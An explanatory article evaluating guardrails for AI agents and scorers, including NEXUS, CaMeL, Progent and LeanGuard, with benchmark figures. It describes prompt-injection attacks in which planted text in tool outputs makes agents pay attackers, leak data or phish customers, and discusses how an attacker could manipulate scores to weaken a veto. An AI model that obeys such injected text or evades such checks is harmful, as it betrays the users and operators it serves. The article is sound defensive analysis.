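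Whatever the learned score, NEXUS never simply allows a plan in which it has found a violation of medium severity or worse. This guarantee is useful, but NEXUS does not always block a plan with a critical violation. According to an appendix to the paper, a critical violation triggers a block independently of any learned score, but the policy contradicts this when there is only one such violation, as does the pseudocode in another appendix. A buyer who relied on that claim would expect a veto that the published design doesn't have.

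The remaining guarantee is only as strong as the confirmation step. If users approve most requests without reading them, a plan with one critical violation and a low score will usually run.

### What the score added

Hossain and colleagues tested NEXUS on 128 artificial plans, each labelled with the correct action. The rules alone gave the correct action for 36.7% of the plans, and the full system did so for 64.1%. The entire gain came from 35 plans with one critical violation each. The rules alone required confirmation for these plans, and adding the score raised this to a block, the correct action for all 35.

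An attacker who kept the score low could undo all of this, sending the 35 plans back to confirmation and returning accuracy to 36.7%. None of the paper's benchmarks has an attacker adjust a plan to lower its score, so we don't know how hard this would be. Several of the features, such as the number of steps and the total cost, depend on how the agent writes its plan, which an attacker may be able to influence by controlling the agent through prompt injection.

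The system also may not need the score for this purpose. A plain rule that blocks any plan with a critical violation would have blocked the same 35 plans, and no attacker could weaken its verdict by changing the score. But the rule might also block plans that need only a confirmation request. The paper's comparison of configurations doesn't include this rule, so we can't tell how the drawbacks compare.

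The score made no difference to which of the artificial plans NEXUS flagged, counting a request for confirmation as a flag. The paper gives both versions an F1 of 0.949, where F1 combines the share of flagged plans that were unsafe with the share of unsafe plans that were flagged. (The paper also reports that NEXUS flagged 97 of 103 unsafe plans and one of 25 safe ones, which gives an F1 of about 0.965.) Because the flags were the same, Hossain and colleagues can say that operators may change the thresholds without affecting safety, but the claim again assumes that users reject unsafe plans when asked to confirm them.

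On AgentHarm, a public benchmark that pairs 176 harmful agent tasks with 176 harmless ones that often use the same tools, both versions had an F1 of 0.591. Hossain and colleagues did not include the text of the user's request in the plan. The published figures imply that NEXUS flagged about 124 of the harmful plans and about 120 of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished them. The score couldn't help because NEXUS computes it from the plan. Identical plans have the same facts and the same score, so D returns the same action for both. A policy can therefore pass the test for every value of s and still give no protection against a harm that x doesn't record.

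Hossain and colleagues found a related gap when a harmful sequence was spread over several turns. They wrote 95 such sessions, and NEXUS missed the critical turn in every one when it judged each turn separately. It caught all 95 once it kept a record of earlier turns, such as which sensitive data the agent had already read, and it raised no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions. This required more facts but no learned component. They haven't tested the method on records of real agents, though.

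NEXUS was also tested with five styles of hostile text injected into documents or tool outputs. It stopped all 100 harmful plans and none of the 100 harmless ones, and the rules alone did the same. Hossain and colleagues call this a sanity check. The wording of the injections varied, but the harmful tool call stayed the same, and NEXUS checks the plan rather than the text that led to it.

They also wrote 200 harder plans without fitting them to the rules' vocabulary. Even without an attack on the score, NEXUS blocked only 30 of the 71 plans it should have blocked. It asked for confirmation on 35 and allowed six.

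### How far attackers can move a financial score

The test allows s to take any value, but a loan applicant can influence a score only through the fields they fill in. Researchers have been measuring what an attacker can achieve this way since at least 2020, when Ghamizi and colleagues published *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*. In these papers, "constraints" are conditions that a record must meet to be valid. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) extended the approach from credit scoring to detectors of malware, phishing and botnet traffic. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) focused on neural networks that read tables of data, and *Foe for Fraud* (2025) focused on attacks that transfer between detectors of credit card fraud.

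A validity constraint rejects a record that makes no sense, such as a loan whose monthly instalment doesn't match its amount and interest rate, whereas a decline rule refuses a request that does make sense. The two 2026 studies described below test scorers under validity constraints but without decline rules, so they measure how much an attacker can change s but don't show how well a complete engine would withstand attack.

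Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) show in *FraudBench* that the answer depends heavily on how the tester handles the constraints. They attacked a neural network trained on loans from the American lender Lending Club and counted the altered records that were valid and changed the model's prediction. When they ignored the constraints during the attack and discarded invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 records remained. When the attack kept every record valid throughout and changed only the fields a borrower can influence, the average was 2,832.3. Both attacks used the same model and the same limit on the size of the changes.

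A bank that ran only the test that filters afterward would conclude its model was almost immune. The paper reports counts rather than success rates, but its sampling figures imply a test set of about 26,800 loans. If the attack covered all of them, roughly one prediction in ten changed. These counts include changes in either direction, so they don't measure how many bad loans a lender would have approved.

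The result for online card payments was the opposite. On IEEE-CIS, a public dataset, attacks that kept the card type and similar categories valid changed an average of 93.7 predictions. The average fell to 4.3 when Zeng and colleagues also froze the fields that an attacker can't change. They explain that the payment model gets much of its information from fields the institution controls, while the loan model relies on fields the borrower controls.

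For the payment model, the assumption that the attacker can choose any score looks too pessimistic, at least for this attack and this size of change. For the loan model, it is much closer to the truth. A company can reduce the risk, but not remove it, by basing the score on fields that applicants can't edit. Even then, a promise that doesn't hold for every value of s still fails the test.

Whether a test counts invalid records can also change which model looks best. Zeng and colleagues attacked three kinds of model using a method that needs no access to a model's internals. On the payment data, when they counted invalid records, the neural network held up best and a model built from decision trees came last. When they removed those records, the tree model did best. A company that picks a vendor by its robustness score should therefore ask how the tester treated invalid records.

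*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) also used Lending Club data and found a milder effect. The attacker could change fields such as income, existing debt, the purpose of the loan and the postcode. The main measure was ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default. A logistic regression's AUC fell from 0.904 to 0.862 under the attacks that used the model's internals to make loans look safer. The number of predicted defaults fell by about 7%, from 17,232 to 15,947. The two papers scale the data differently and let the borrower change different fields, so their results can't be compared directly.

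Both studies also tried to harden the models by training them on attacked examples. Zeng and colleagues measured how well a model ranks the rare bad cases first, on a scale where higher is better. The attack on the loan model lowered this measure from 0.308 to 0.105, and the extra training brought it back to 0.316. Limiting extreme input values to a normal range, which takes less computation, left it at 0.105. But the hardened model faced the same kind of attack it had trained on, and an adaptive attacker could choose a different one.

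Niewzwaag and colleagues tested whether training a model on one attack protects it against others. Training on an attack that used the model's internals protected well against another of the same family, but only weakly against random corruption of the fields. Mixing several attacks in training gave the most balanced results. When the test attack matched the training attack, some attack-trained models scored higher on attacked loans (ROC AUC up to 0.980) than ordinary models did on untouched ones (about 0.905). An attack should not make defaults easier to predict. One likely explanation is that the models learned to recognise traces of the particular attack, which would help little against an attacker who leaves different ones.

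## What if the facts the rules read are wrong or forged?

A loan applicant who overstates their income may get a better score from the learned model and may also get past a written rule that declines anyone earning under $30,000. The rule correctly compares the stated income with $30,000, but the stated income is false. A rule layer can only apply its rules to the facts it receives, so its guarantees are no more reliable than those facts.

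We can extend the test for learned scores to cover false facts. If an attacker can write a fact, that fact belongs in s along with the score. A promise then holds only if it holds for every value the attacker could write. To apply the test, an engineer needs to know who can write each fact.

### Five sources for one fact

Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and a rule allows it to pay only known payees. There are at least five ways the gate could check whether a payee is known. The table lists them roughly from hardest to easiest for an outsider to falsify.

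| Source | How the gate learns that the payee is known | Who can make this false |
|---|---|---|
| Backend record | The account number is in the company's payee register | Anyone who can edit the register |
| The user's own words | An employee tells the agent that the company has paid this supplier before | The employee, or anyone who deceives or impersonates them |
| Text of the proposed action | The agent's tool call contains the entry "known payee: yes" | The agent's model, and anyone who steers it through prompt injection |
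| Text retrieved from outside | The invoice describes the sender as an existing supplier | Anyone who can send an invoice |
| Output of another model | A second model reads the invoice and labels the payee as known | Anyone who can influence what that model reads, and the model may also be wrong by itself |

With the register, the rule guarantees that money goes only to accounts someone has entered there. But a record is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy source that can write to it, so the guarantee fails if the agent also has a tool for adding payees, or if a program copies bank details from incoming invoices into the register.

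How much trust the user's words deserve depends on who the user is. An employee spending the company's money is more likely to be mistaken than dishonest. A customer who asks for a refund to "my usual account" may be the attacker, in which case their word deserves no more trust than an invoice from a stranger.

Only part of the action's text is reliable. The account number in the tool call shows where the money will go, as long as the payment function uses that same number. The entry "known payee: yes" is only a claim by the model. A well-built gate looks up the call's account number in the register and ignores the claim.

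The model's output ranks last because the model reads the invoice and adds its own errors to whatever the sender wrote. A model that reads only internal records would rank higher, although it could still confuse two suppliers with similar names.

### Shields and the state they assume

Robot designers face the same problem when a rule depends on the robot's location. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and some of those trials can be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that builds a rule layer, called a *shield*, for such an agent. An engineer supplies the safety requirements, written in a formal logic, and a simplified model of the environment. The resulting shield checks the agent's actions and overrides any that would break the requirements.

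The shield can protect even a badly trained agent because it doesn't depend on how the learner works, but it does need a model of the environment. According to the paper, this is the method's main drawback and can't be avoided, because if the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment, someone has to describe which actions are unsafe in which states.

The shield also needs a correct estimate of the agent's state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) considers an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. If the network places the aircraft at the centre of the taxiway when it is at the left edge, the shield may permit a left turn onto the grass, even though it applies its rule correctly to the position it was given.

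Scarbro and colleagues first prove what a shield guarantees when the state is always correct. For each state and action, their shield computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps, assuming that the aircraft acts as safely as possible afterwards. It allows the action only if this probability is at most a chosen limit, λ. If the aircraft starts in a safe state and always has an allowed action, the probability that it reaches an unsafe state within n steps is at most

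1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

This bound rises quickly with the number of steps. With λ at 0.1, the strictest setting tested, it is 10% for one step, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. The real risk may be much lower, but to guarantee a risk of at most 1% over thirty steps, an engineer would have to set λ to about 0.0003.

To handle the network's mistakes, they replace its single estimate with a set of possible states. They build this set using *conformal prediction*, which uses labelled examples to make the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then allows an action only if it would allow that action in every state in the set. For example, if the aircraft might be at the centre or at the left edge, the shield blocks a left turn.

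The proof does not extend to this version. The 95% applies only to images drawn from the same distribution as the labelled examples. Those examples come from an agent without the shield, and a shielded aircraft will tend to visit different positions and see different images. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new examples with the shield on and repeating the process, but they leave that procedure, and any proof of safety for the whole run, to future work. They claim in the abstract that the shield "provides run-time safety guarantees under perception errors", which is more than they prove.

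Even if the 95% guarantee held for each image and the errors were independent, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of thirty sets missed the true state. Not every miss would lead to an unsafe action, but the per-image figure is a poor guide to the safety of a whole journey.

They tested the method in simulation on a small wheeled robot instead of the aircraft, using 5,500 camera images and 15 possible states. With 95% sets, the robot generally failed less often and completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that relied on the single estimate. With 99% and 99.5% sets, it completed fewer runs because the sets were so large that often no action was safe in every state they contained, and the robot got stuck. An aircraft on the ground can stop and call for help when this happens, but many systems have no safe way to stop.

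Nobody tampered with the images in these tests. If someone painted a false centre line on the taxiway, the images would be unlike the labelled examples, and the 95% figure would no longer apply.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) belongs to another line of work, which models agents that never observe their state directly and must infer it from uncertain evidence. Scarbro and colleagues object that earlier shields of this type need a model of how each position produces a camera image, which can be infeasible to build.

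### When a solver checks a translation

Rules about language need a similar step that turns sentences into facts a program can test. AWS sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that uses language models for this step and a logic solver for the rest. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

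First, a language model translates a company's policy document into a set of logical rules, M, which the company's experts can review and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into a premise P and a conclusion C. A solver then checks whether C follows from M and P, and if it does, the service labels the answer "valid".

In one example, a park charges different fees by season and age, and visitors can pay part of the fee with credits bought at a discount. A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that $35.40 isn't enough. The solver finds that the reply doesn't follow from the policy, because a visitor who buys $15 worth of credits pays about $35.34 in total. Two Claude models had accepted the reply when An and colleagues asked them to check it.

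The solver's proof covers only the step from M and P to C. It doesn't establish that M matches the written policy, or that P and C match what the chatbot said. If the translation drops the word "not" from an answer, the solver may correctly prove a sentence that the chatbot never wrote. To reduce this risk, the service has three language models translate each answer. By default, it accepts a translation only if the solver finds that all three mean the same thing, though the models may still share the same misreading.

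AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure. An and colleagues got less favorable results when they ran the service three times on 563 answers (1,689 decisions). It approved 179 answers, ten of them wrongly.

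An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness", meaning the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. In the strict sense, a check is sound only if it lets no forbidden answer through. A check that rejected every answer would score 100% on their measure, and they acknowledge that the measure rewards a system for holding back. They therefore also report recall, the share of correct answers that the service approved, which was 14.9%. The service's overall accuracy was 42.4%.

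About one approval in 18 was wrong. An attacker has no reason to submit correct answers, so they would care more about the share of wrong answers that were approved, which was ten out of 558, or 1.8%. This is three times the rate of wrong approvals across all decisions, because that rate also counts correct answers in its total. A persistent attacker could also search for wrong answers that pass.

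The comparisons suggest that much of the service's caution comes from requiring the three translations to agree. On this test, the solver-based check with only one translation wrongly approved 27 answers and had a recall of 28.0%. A panel of three LLM judges that had to agree, with no solver, performed about the same, wrongly approving 30 answers with a recall of 32.4%.

An and colleagues created most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition or negating a claim, and they note that language models' real errors may look different. Their test set is not public, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement, but anyone can test the service itself.

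No human had reviewed the rules in that test. In a smaller study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of review cut wrong approvals from two to zero and raised recall from 25% to 45.5%. But the test had only 18 wrong answers, and approving none of them is consistent with a true wrong-approval rate of up to about 15%. The reviewers had also used about two-thirds of the test cases while correcting the rules.

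A language model revised rejected answers for up to ten rounds to get them approved. The service approved an answer to only one of 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable. The judge-based methods approved answers to between nine and all 14 after the same process. This is some evidence that the service resists repeated attempts, though the model was trying to improve its answers rather than deceive the check.

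AWS claims less for its Automated Reasoning checks in its documentation than in its advertising. It states that the checks provide no protection against prompt injection, because they validate whatever text they receive. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, they also return findings without blocking anything, so a customer who wants a veto has to write the code that refuses the answer. *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends testing the rules first and the translation separately, which at least lets a customer tell which of the two has failed.

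Several researchers are trying to check the translation itself. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. They treat agreement as evidence that the translation is faithful, but a model that misreads a word the same way both times would still pass.

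*FOL-Proof* (2026) instead derives possible readings of a sentence and certifies a formula if it is equivalent to one of them. The certificate depends on each derived reading being one the sentence can have.

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) aim to guarantee only that a formula is *sufficient* for a statement, meaning at least as strict. A company can then enforce the formula without allowing anything the statement forbids. For the payee rule, "the account is in the register and we paid it last year" is sufficient for "the payee is known". Enforcing this formula may block a legitimate supplier, but it won't let through an unknown payee. Someone must still judge correctly that the formula is at least as strict as the English sentence, and for ordinary language Acar and Goldweber use a language model to do this. They have machine-checked their proofs, but the guarantee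 for ordinary language holds only if the model never accepts a formula as sufficient when it isn't.

### Can rules decide from an action's text?

*AgentTrust* divides threats from agents by whether a rule could recognise them. A *lexical* threat contains text that harmless actions almost never contain, such as a command to delete an entire file system. A *semantic* threat looks the same as a harmless action and differs only in its destination, content, scope or purpose. The paper's central claim is that no number of rules can distinguish a semantic threat from the harmless action it resembles.

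In most of the paper's examples, the safe and harmful actions differ in ways a rule could test. In one pair, an agent sends either usage statistics to its company's server or stolen passwords to an attacker's. The destination is part of the request, so a rule can compare it with an approved list. In another pair, a database query either reads a hundred rows or exports a whole table to an outside machine. The database can block the export, however the query is worded, by denying the agent's account permission to export. A list of banned phrases would miss other ways to write the query, as *AgentTrust* correctly points out.

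A harder pair is two uploads to the same approved storage service, one of them to a folder the attacker controls. A rule that checks only the service allows both. A list of approved folders would block the upload to the attacker's folder, but it wouldn't stop the agent from putting secret data in an approved folder that the attacker could read.

The two actions can be identical, character for character, in only one pair, where the engineer and the thief request the same stored password. An LLM judge that reads only the command can't tell them apart any better than a rule can. A judge might succeed if it were also given the user's request or the earlier steps, but a rule could use some of those facts too. The mechanism is limited by what it can observe, which Hamlen and colleagues distinguish from how much it can compute.

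The paper's measurements don't show a clean division either. The extra hand-written rules left accuracy unchanged in three semantic categories: databases, supply chains, and monitoring tasks that look suspicious but are often harmless. But accuracy improved in two other categories that the results table labels as semantic, rising from 52% to 65% on outgoing network traffic and from 36% to 48% on software-deployment pipelines. Elsewhere, the paper counts these gains as successes against recognisable signatures.

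The author wrote the extra rules for cloud services and deployment systems, which probably explains why they did little for databases. The added rules caught more attacks without blocking or flagging a larger share of harmless actions, which counts against the paper's argument that a rule that catches a semantic threat must also block its harmless counterpart. The paper also relies on a "maximally" tuned rule set that reached only 47.6%, but that set is described as four rules that match invented web domains from an older benchmark, so it can't show where a serious effort would level off.

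The LLM judge's success also counts against the strict version of the claim. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct verdict for 86% of the database actions, compared with 29% for the rules. Suppose a share p of the actions were in identical pairs with opposite labels. A judge that saw only the action could get at most half of that share right, so its expected accuracy would be at most 1 − p/2. A score of 86% would therefore put p at no more than about 28%. Most of the actions must have contained some difference that the judge could use but the rules did not capture.

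The results do support a weaker claim, that hand-written patterns perform poorly on unfamiliar actions and language models perform better. On the 189 held-out actions, the judge scored 85% overall and the extended rules 56%. On 630 actions closer to what the rules were designed for, the rules alone scored 95.4% and the best judge alone 91.0%. The held-out set averages about 24 actions per category, so a few cases could change any category's result by ten points. *AgentTrust* also acknowledges that its test doesn't include attackers who adapt to the guard. This matters especially for the judge, because the attacker may write some of the text it reads.

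A gate's designer would find it more useful to ask where the deciding fact is stored. For a payment, the account number is in the tool call and the list of known payees is in a register. The reason for fetching a password may not be written down anywhere, but a company can sometimes change that, for example by allowing the agent to fetch a password only while an engineer has an open incident ticket for the same system. A rule can check for the ticket without error, so an attacker would have to open a false ticket or wait for a real one.

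## How well do gates on tool calls hold under attack?

An attacker who wants a stored password can word the request in many ways and hide it in an e-mail, a web page or a code comment. Whatever the wording, the agent still has to issue a tool call to fetch the password. A text filter has to recognise every version of the request, while a monitor on tool calls, or *gate*, only has to recognise the call. The gate can block the call even when the attacker's text has misled the agent's model.

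Among gates on tool calls, CaMeL sets the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text. Progent limits which calls the agent may make, and LeanGuard checks each call against a policy using a decision procedure that its developers have proved correct.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which builds on an arrangement of two language models. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes this arrangement formally. A planner that never receives outside text has the tools and runs a fixed plan. A second, *quarantined* model reads the e-mails and web pages, but it has no tools and can only answer the questions in the plan.

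Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay the invoice in a plumber's e-mail. The plan fetches the e-mail, uses the quarantined model to extract the amount and account number, and makes the payment. If the e-mail also contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address, it may fool the quarantined model. But that model has no mail tool, and the plan has no step that sends mail.

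The attacker can still get the quarantined model to return a false account number, which the plan would then use. CaMeL therefore tags every value, and an interpreter checks the tags before each call to control what the agent may do with the value. A policy could refuse to pay an account number that came only from an e-mail. The interpreter sets the tags itself, so neither model can relabel a value.

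Dongol describes CaMeL's security as "argued by design rather than proved", and tests the idea on small formal models of agents with CaMeL-style tags. One agent reads the user's private notes and an outsider's e-mail, has the quarantined model write a reply based on both, and tries to send it. Because the notes are private, the interpreter tags the reply as private, and the gate blocks it. Nothing leaks, whatever the quarantined model writes, but the gate also blocks a reply that reveals nothing private.

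In another of these models, the plan sends the outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both digits are public constants, so every message passes the tag check. If an injection makes the answer depend on the notes, the digit reveals one fact about them. CaMeL's strict mode also tags values with the conditions that led to them. This should close the channel, but Dongol's proofs don't cover strict mode.

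### Progent limits the calls

Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues, uses rules about tool names and arguments to apply the principle of *least privilege*, which gives a program only the powers it needs. It doesn't require a fixed plan. For the plumber's invoice, the rules might allow payments of up to $2,000 to accounts in the payee register and block every other tool. An injected order to e-mail the customer list would then fail because no rule allows the agent to send mail.

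The guarantee covers only the calls that the rules forbid. Under the invoice rules, an attacker could still persuade the model to pay the wrong supplier if that supplier is in the register. A rule that checks only the tool's name and arguments also can't detect that the agent is paying the same invoice twice, because the call doesn't include past payments.

Other teams have since used both systems as baselines. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, messaging and travel tasks while reading text with planted instructions. The table gives the results for two models, along with those of SecureGARD, the team's own gate.

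| Model | Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 67.4% | 37.3% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Progent | 45.3% | 33.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | CaMeL | 30.3% | 33.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | SecureGARD | 58.8% | 61.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | None | 87.3% | 69.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Progent | 67.3% | 68.8% | 2.5% |
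| Qwen3.8-Flash | CaMeL | 29.1% | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | SecureGARD | 61.4% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but it made agents fail more than half of the tasks they could do without it. Progent cut attack success by 17 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini, but by only 0.3 points with Qwen3.8-Flash, which already resisted almost all of the attacks. It still lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's success on ordinary tasks by 20 points.

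CaMeL's 0.7% attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that its check failed. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the attacker's goal is achieved, and a permitted step of the plan that uses a corrupted answer might achieve it.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose environments change as the agent works, CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero with both models but completed none of the tasks. This result therefore doesn't show that CaMeL can block attacks while doing useful work. One likely reason it failed the tasks is that its planner has to commit to a plan before it sees what the environment contains.

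These figures come from the developers of a competing system, who had less reason to tune CaMeL and Progent than their own gate. CaMeL's planner must write a whole plan in advance, which may be harder for the relatively small models in this test. Progent's results depend on the rules someone gives it. Results from these particular set-ups don't establish the best that either design can do.

### How LeanGuard decides

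*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate written in Lean 4, a programming language that lets people write mathematical proofs about their programs and checks those proofs mechanically. The agent works as usual and never writes rules or proofs. When it proposes a tool call, the surrounding program intercepts the call, takes a snapshot of the company's records, and gathers the facts the policy needs.

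A policy consists of three kinds of rule. A *permit* places an action in an allowed class, and LeanGuard denies any action without one. A *requirement* adds a condition that must also hold, such as "the order belongs to this customer". A *forbid* blocks an action outright. For a proposed call in context c, where the context includes the call, the trusted facts and the history of earlier events, LeanGuard decides as follows:

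allow ⇔ (p₁(c) ∨ p₂(c) ∨ …) ∧ (r₁(c) ∧ r₂(c) ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁(c) ∧ ¬f₂(c) ∧ …) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

The p's are the permits that apply to the call, the r's are the requirements, and the f's are the forbids. At least one permit and every requirement must hold, no forbid may hold, and the evaluation must finish without an error.

The last condition makes the gate fail-closed. Suppose a forbid rule blocks refunds to accounts on a fraud list, and the list fails to load. If the program treated "the account is on the list" as false, the refund would go through. Stripe's engine treats any comparison with a missing value this way. LeanGuard distinguishes "false" from "unknown" and refuses the call if a relevant fact is unknown.

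Rules can also refer to the past. LeanGuard has operators for what was true at the previous relevant event, what happened at least once before, and what has stayed true since some earlier event. A policy can use them to require an agent to look up an order before changing it, or to prevent it from exchanging the same order twice. The operators can apply to just the events for a single order or customer, so looking up one order doesn't authorise a change to another.

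### One exchange, step by step

Sankar and colleagues describe a customer who asks a shop's agent to exchange an item for a more expensive one. An attacker plants a note in a tool's output saying that the customer has already approved the exchange and telling the agent to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. Without a gate, the agent follows the note and never asks the customer.

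With LeanGuard, the agent proposes the same exchange. The shop's tools have a permit, and the records show that the order belongs to the customer. But the gift card is not on the customer's account, and the system has no record that the customer confirmed this exchange. These two requirements fail, so LeanGuard denies the call. The planted note has no effect on the decision because LeanGuard never counts text in a tool's output as evidence.

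LeanGuard then returns the names of the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer to confirm. The customer sees the details on a trusted screen and approves them. That approval covers only this exchange, with these arguments and the current state of the records, and the agent can use it only once. The agent repeats the call, now with a valid payment method, and LeanGuard allows it.

LeanGuard writes a reservation into its journal before the exchange runs. If the shop's server then doesn't respond, the agent can't simply retry, because the journal shows that an exchange may already have gone through.

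### What the theorem covers

The soundness theorem guarantees that, for every policy and context, if LeanGuard returns "allow", the context satisfies the formula above. Each rule in the formula is read according to an independent definition in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Sankar and colleagues also prove the converse, so the check is exact with respect to the written policy. Lean checks these proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so they don't slow down individual calls.

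The theorem rules out a specific kind of mistake, in which the program that evaluates the rules misinterprets them. Such mistakes are plausible in rules about time, where "since" and "once" are easy to get wrong. To conclude that the agent can't cause a forbidden change, however, we need three further assumptions:

- The program that gathers the facts reports the company's records faithfully.
- Every consequential call passes through the gate.
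- The Lean policy expresses what the company wants.

The formula contains no learned score, so a deceived agent can only propose tool calls, not weaken the veto. But in the tests, one fact did come from a model: whether the customer had approved the call. No real customers took part, so a separate call to a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and judged approval from the dialogue. If that model wrongly records consent, LeanGuard follows its rules correctly and still allows a tool call that the customer never approved. The theorem explicitly excludes the step from conversation to consent record.

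### One benchmark had no attacks, the other allowed no writes

Sankar and colleagues first tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company under written policies. They turned the parts of these policies that a gate can enforce into 45 rules, which a language model drafted and people corrected. Five Qwen models then attempted 278 tasks each.

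Without a gate, the agents made 33 calls that broke the Lean policy and changed the records, in 28 of the 1,390 conversations. The true number may be higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented. Most of the 33 calls skipped a required earlier step or didn't fit the current state of the records. With LeanGuard, the agents made no calls that broke the policy and changed the records.

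Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the zero follows from LeanGuard's design, because LeanGuard runs only the calls that its policy allows and they counted violations of that same policy. They also found violations in 36 conversations with Progent and 22 with ToolSafe, a learned guard. Neither result differs significantly from the 28 without a gate. Most of the violating calls that Progent allowed were of the same two kinds, such as changing a phone line before identifying the customer. The comparison favours LeanGuard because it measures every system against LeanGuard's rules.

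When LeanGuard told the agent which rule a blocked call had failed, task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.21). When it said only that the call had not run, success fell to 68.9%, which chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.007). Even with the fuller feedback, the loss was concentrated in the shop tasks, where success fell by about eight points. Part of that loss may be due to a rule that lets the agent modify an order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls across both versions of the gate.

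An LLM judge that read the conversations found policy violations in 6.5% of those with the gate and full feedback, compared with 9.7% without a gate. The judge was sometimes wrong, as when it objected to 18 roaming activations even though the records showed that the customers were abroad. But it also found real gaps. No rule prohibited handing customers over to a human too early, and in at least one case the simulated confirmation screen recorded an approval that ignored the customer's payment limit. The proofs couldn't catch either problem, because the first was a missing rule and the second was an incorrect record.

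The τ²-bench tests did not include attacks, so Sankar and colleagues used DTap, which tests agents with deliberate attacks. In a *direct* attack, the hostile instruction is in the user's request. In an *indirect* attack, it is in something the agent reads. They ran LeanGuard in seven of DTap's 14 domains with a read-only policy that let the agent look up public data and the customer's own records but not change anything. The table shows the rates without and with the gate.

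| Domain | Legitimate tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% | 13.0% → 1.2% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% | 20.9% → 10.8% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% | 19.8% → 9.7% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% | 41.2% → 2.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% | 27.6% → 0.0% |
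| Legal | 9.2% → 0.0% | 55.0% → 0.0% | 4.6% → 0.0% |
| File system | 22.2% → 3.0% | no such tests | 5.3% → 0.0% |
| All | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% | 22.3% → 3.8% |

Telecom lost no legitimate work because customers there mostly wanted information, such as the amount of a bill, while many of the attacks needed to change something. A read-only policy allows the lookups and blocks the changes. In finance, the customer and the attacker might both want the agent to place a trade, and the policy blocks both. The 0% attack success in that domain is therefore weak evidence of how well LeanGuard would protect a working trading agent. Sankar and colleagues accept this and call such results an upper bound on the protection.

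They also traced the 1,918 legitimate cases that an agent solved without the gate but failed with it. In 992 of these, all in the medical domain, the gate refused to register the patient, so no later step could succeed. Another 810 needed a change that the read-only policy didn't authorise, such as a booking or a trade. Outside the medical domain, the gate reduces legitimate success from 60.2% to 24.3%, direct attack success from 59.9% to 2.5%, and indirect attack success from 15.4% to 4.5%.

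All these rates exclude attempts the benchmark couldn't score, for instance because the conversation grew too long. Unscored attempts made up about 10% of the total without the gate and 14% with it, which adds some uncertainty to the comparison.

LeanGuard also stopped 5,792 calls in DTap because it couldn't determine what they would do. Nearly half were general shell commands, which can start any program. No checker can predict the effects of every program, so LeanGuard blocks these commands. This keeps the guarantee but makes the agent much less useful for system administration.

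The tests don't show how many attacks would succeed against LeanGuard when its policy lets agents do their whole job, which is the case that matters most to a company. The τ²-bench policy allowed the changes that customers wanted, but that test included no attacks. DTap did include attacks, under a policy that allowed no changes. The theorem would still hold under a more permissive policy, but an attacker would have many more permitted calls to use.

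### Harm that needs no tool call

With LeanGuard in place, 289 attacks in DTap still succeeded. The gate allowed no call that changed anything in these attacks, and in 158 of them it allowed no call at all. The harm was in the agents' replies, which told customers the wrong amount for a bill, asked for passport or card details under a false pretext, misstated company policy, or gave a manipulated diagnosis.

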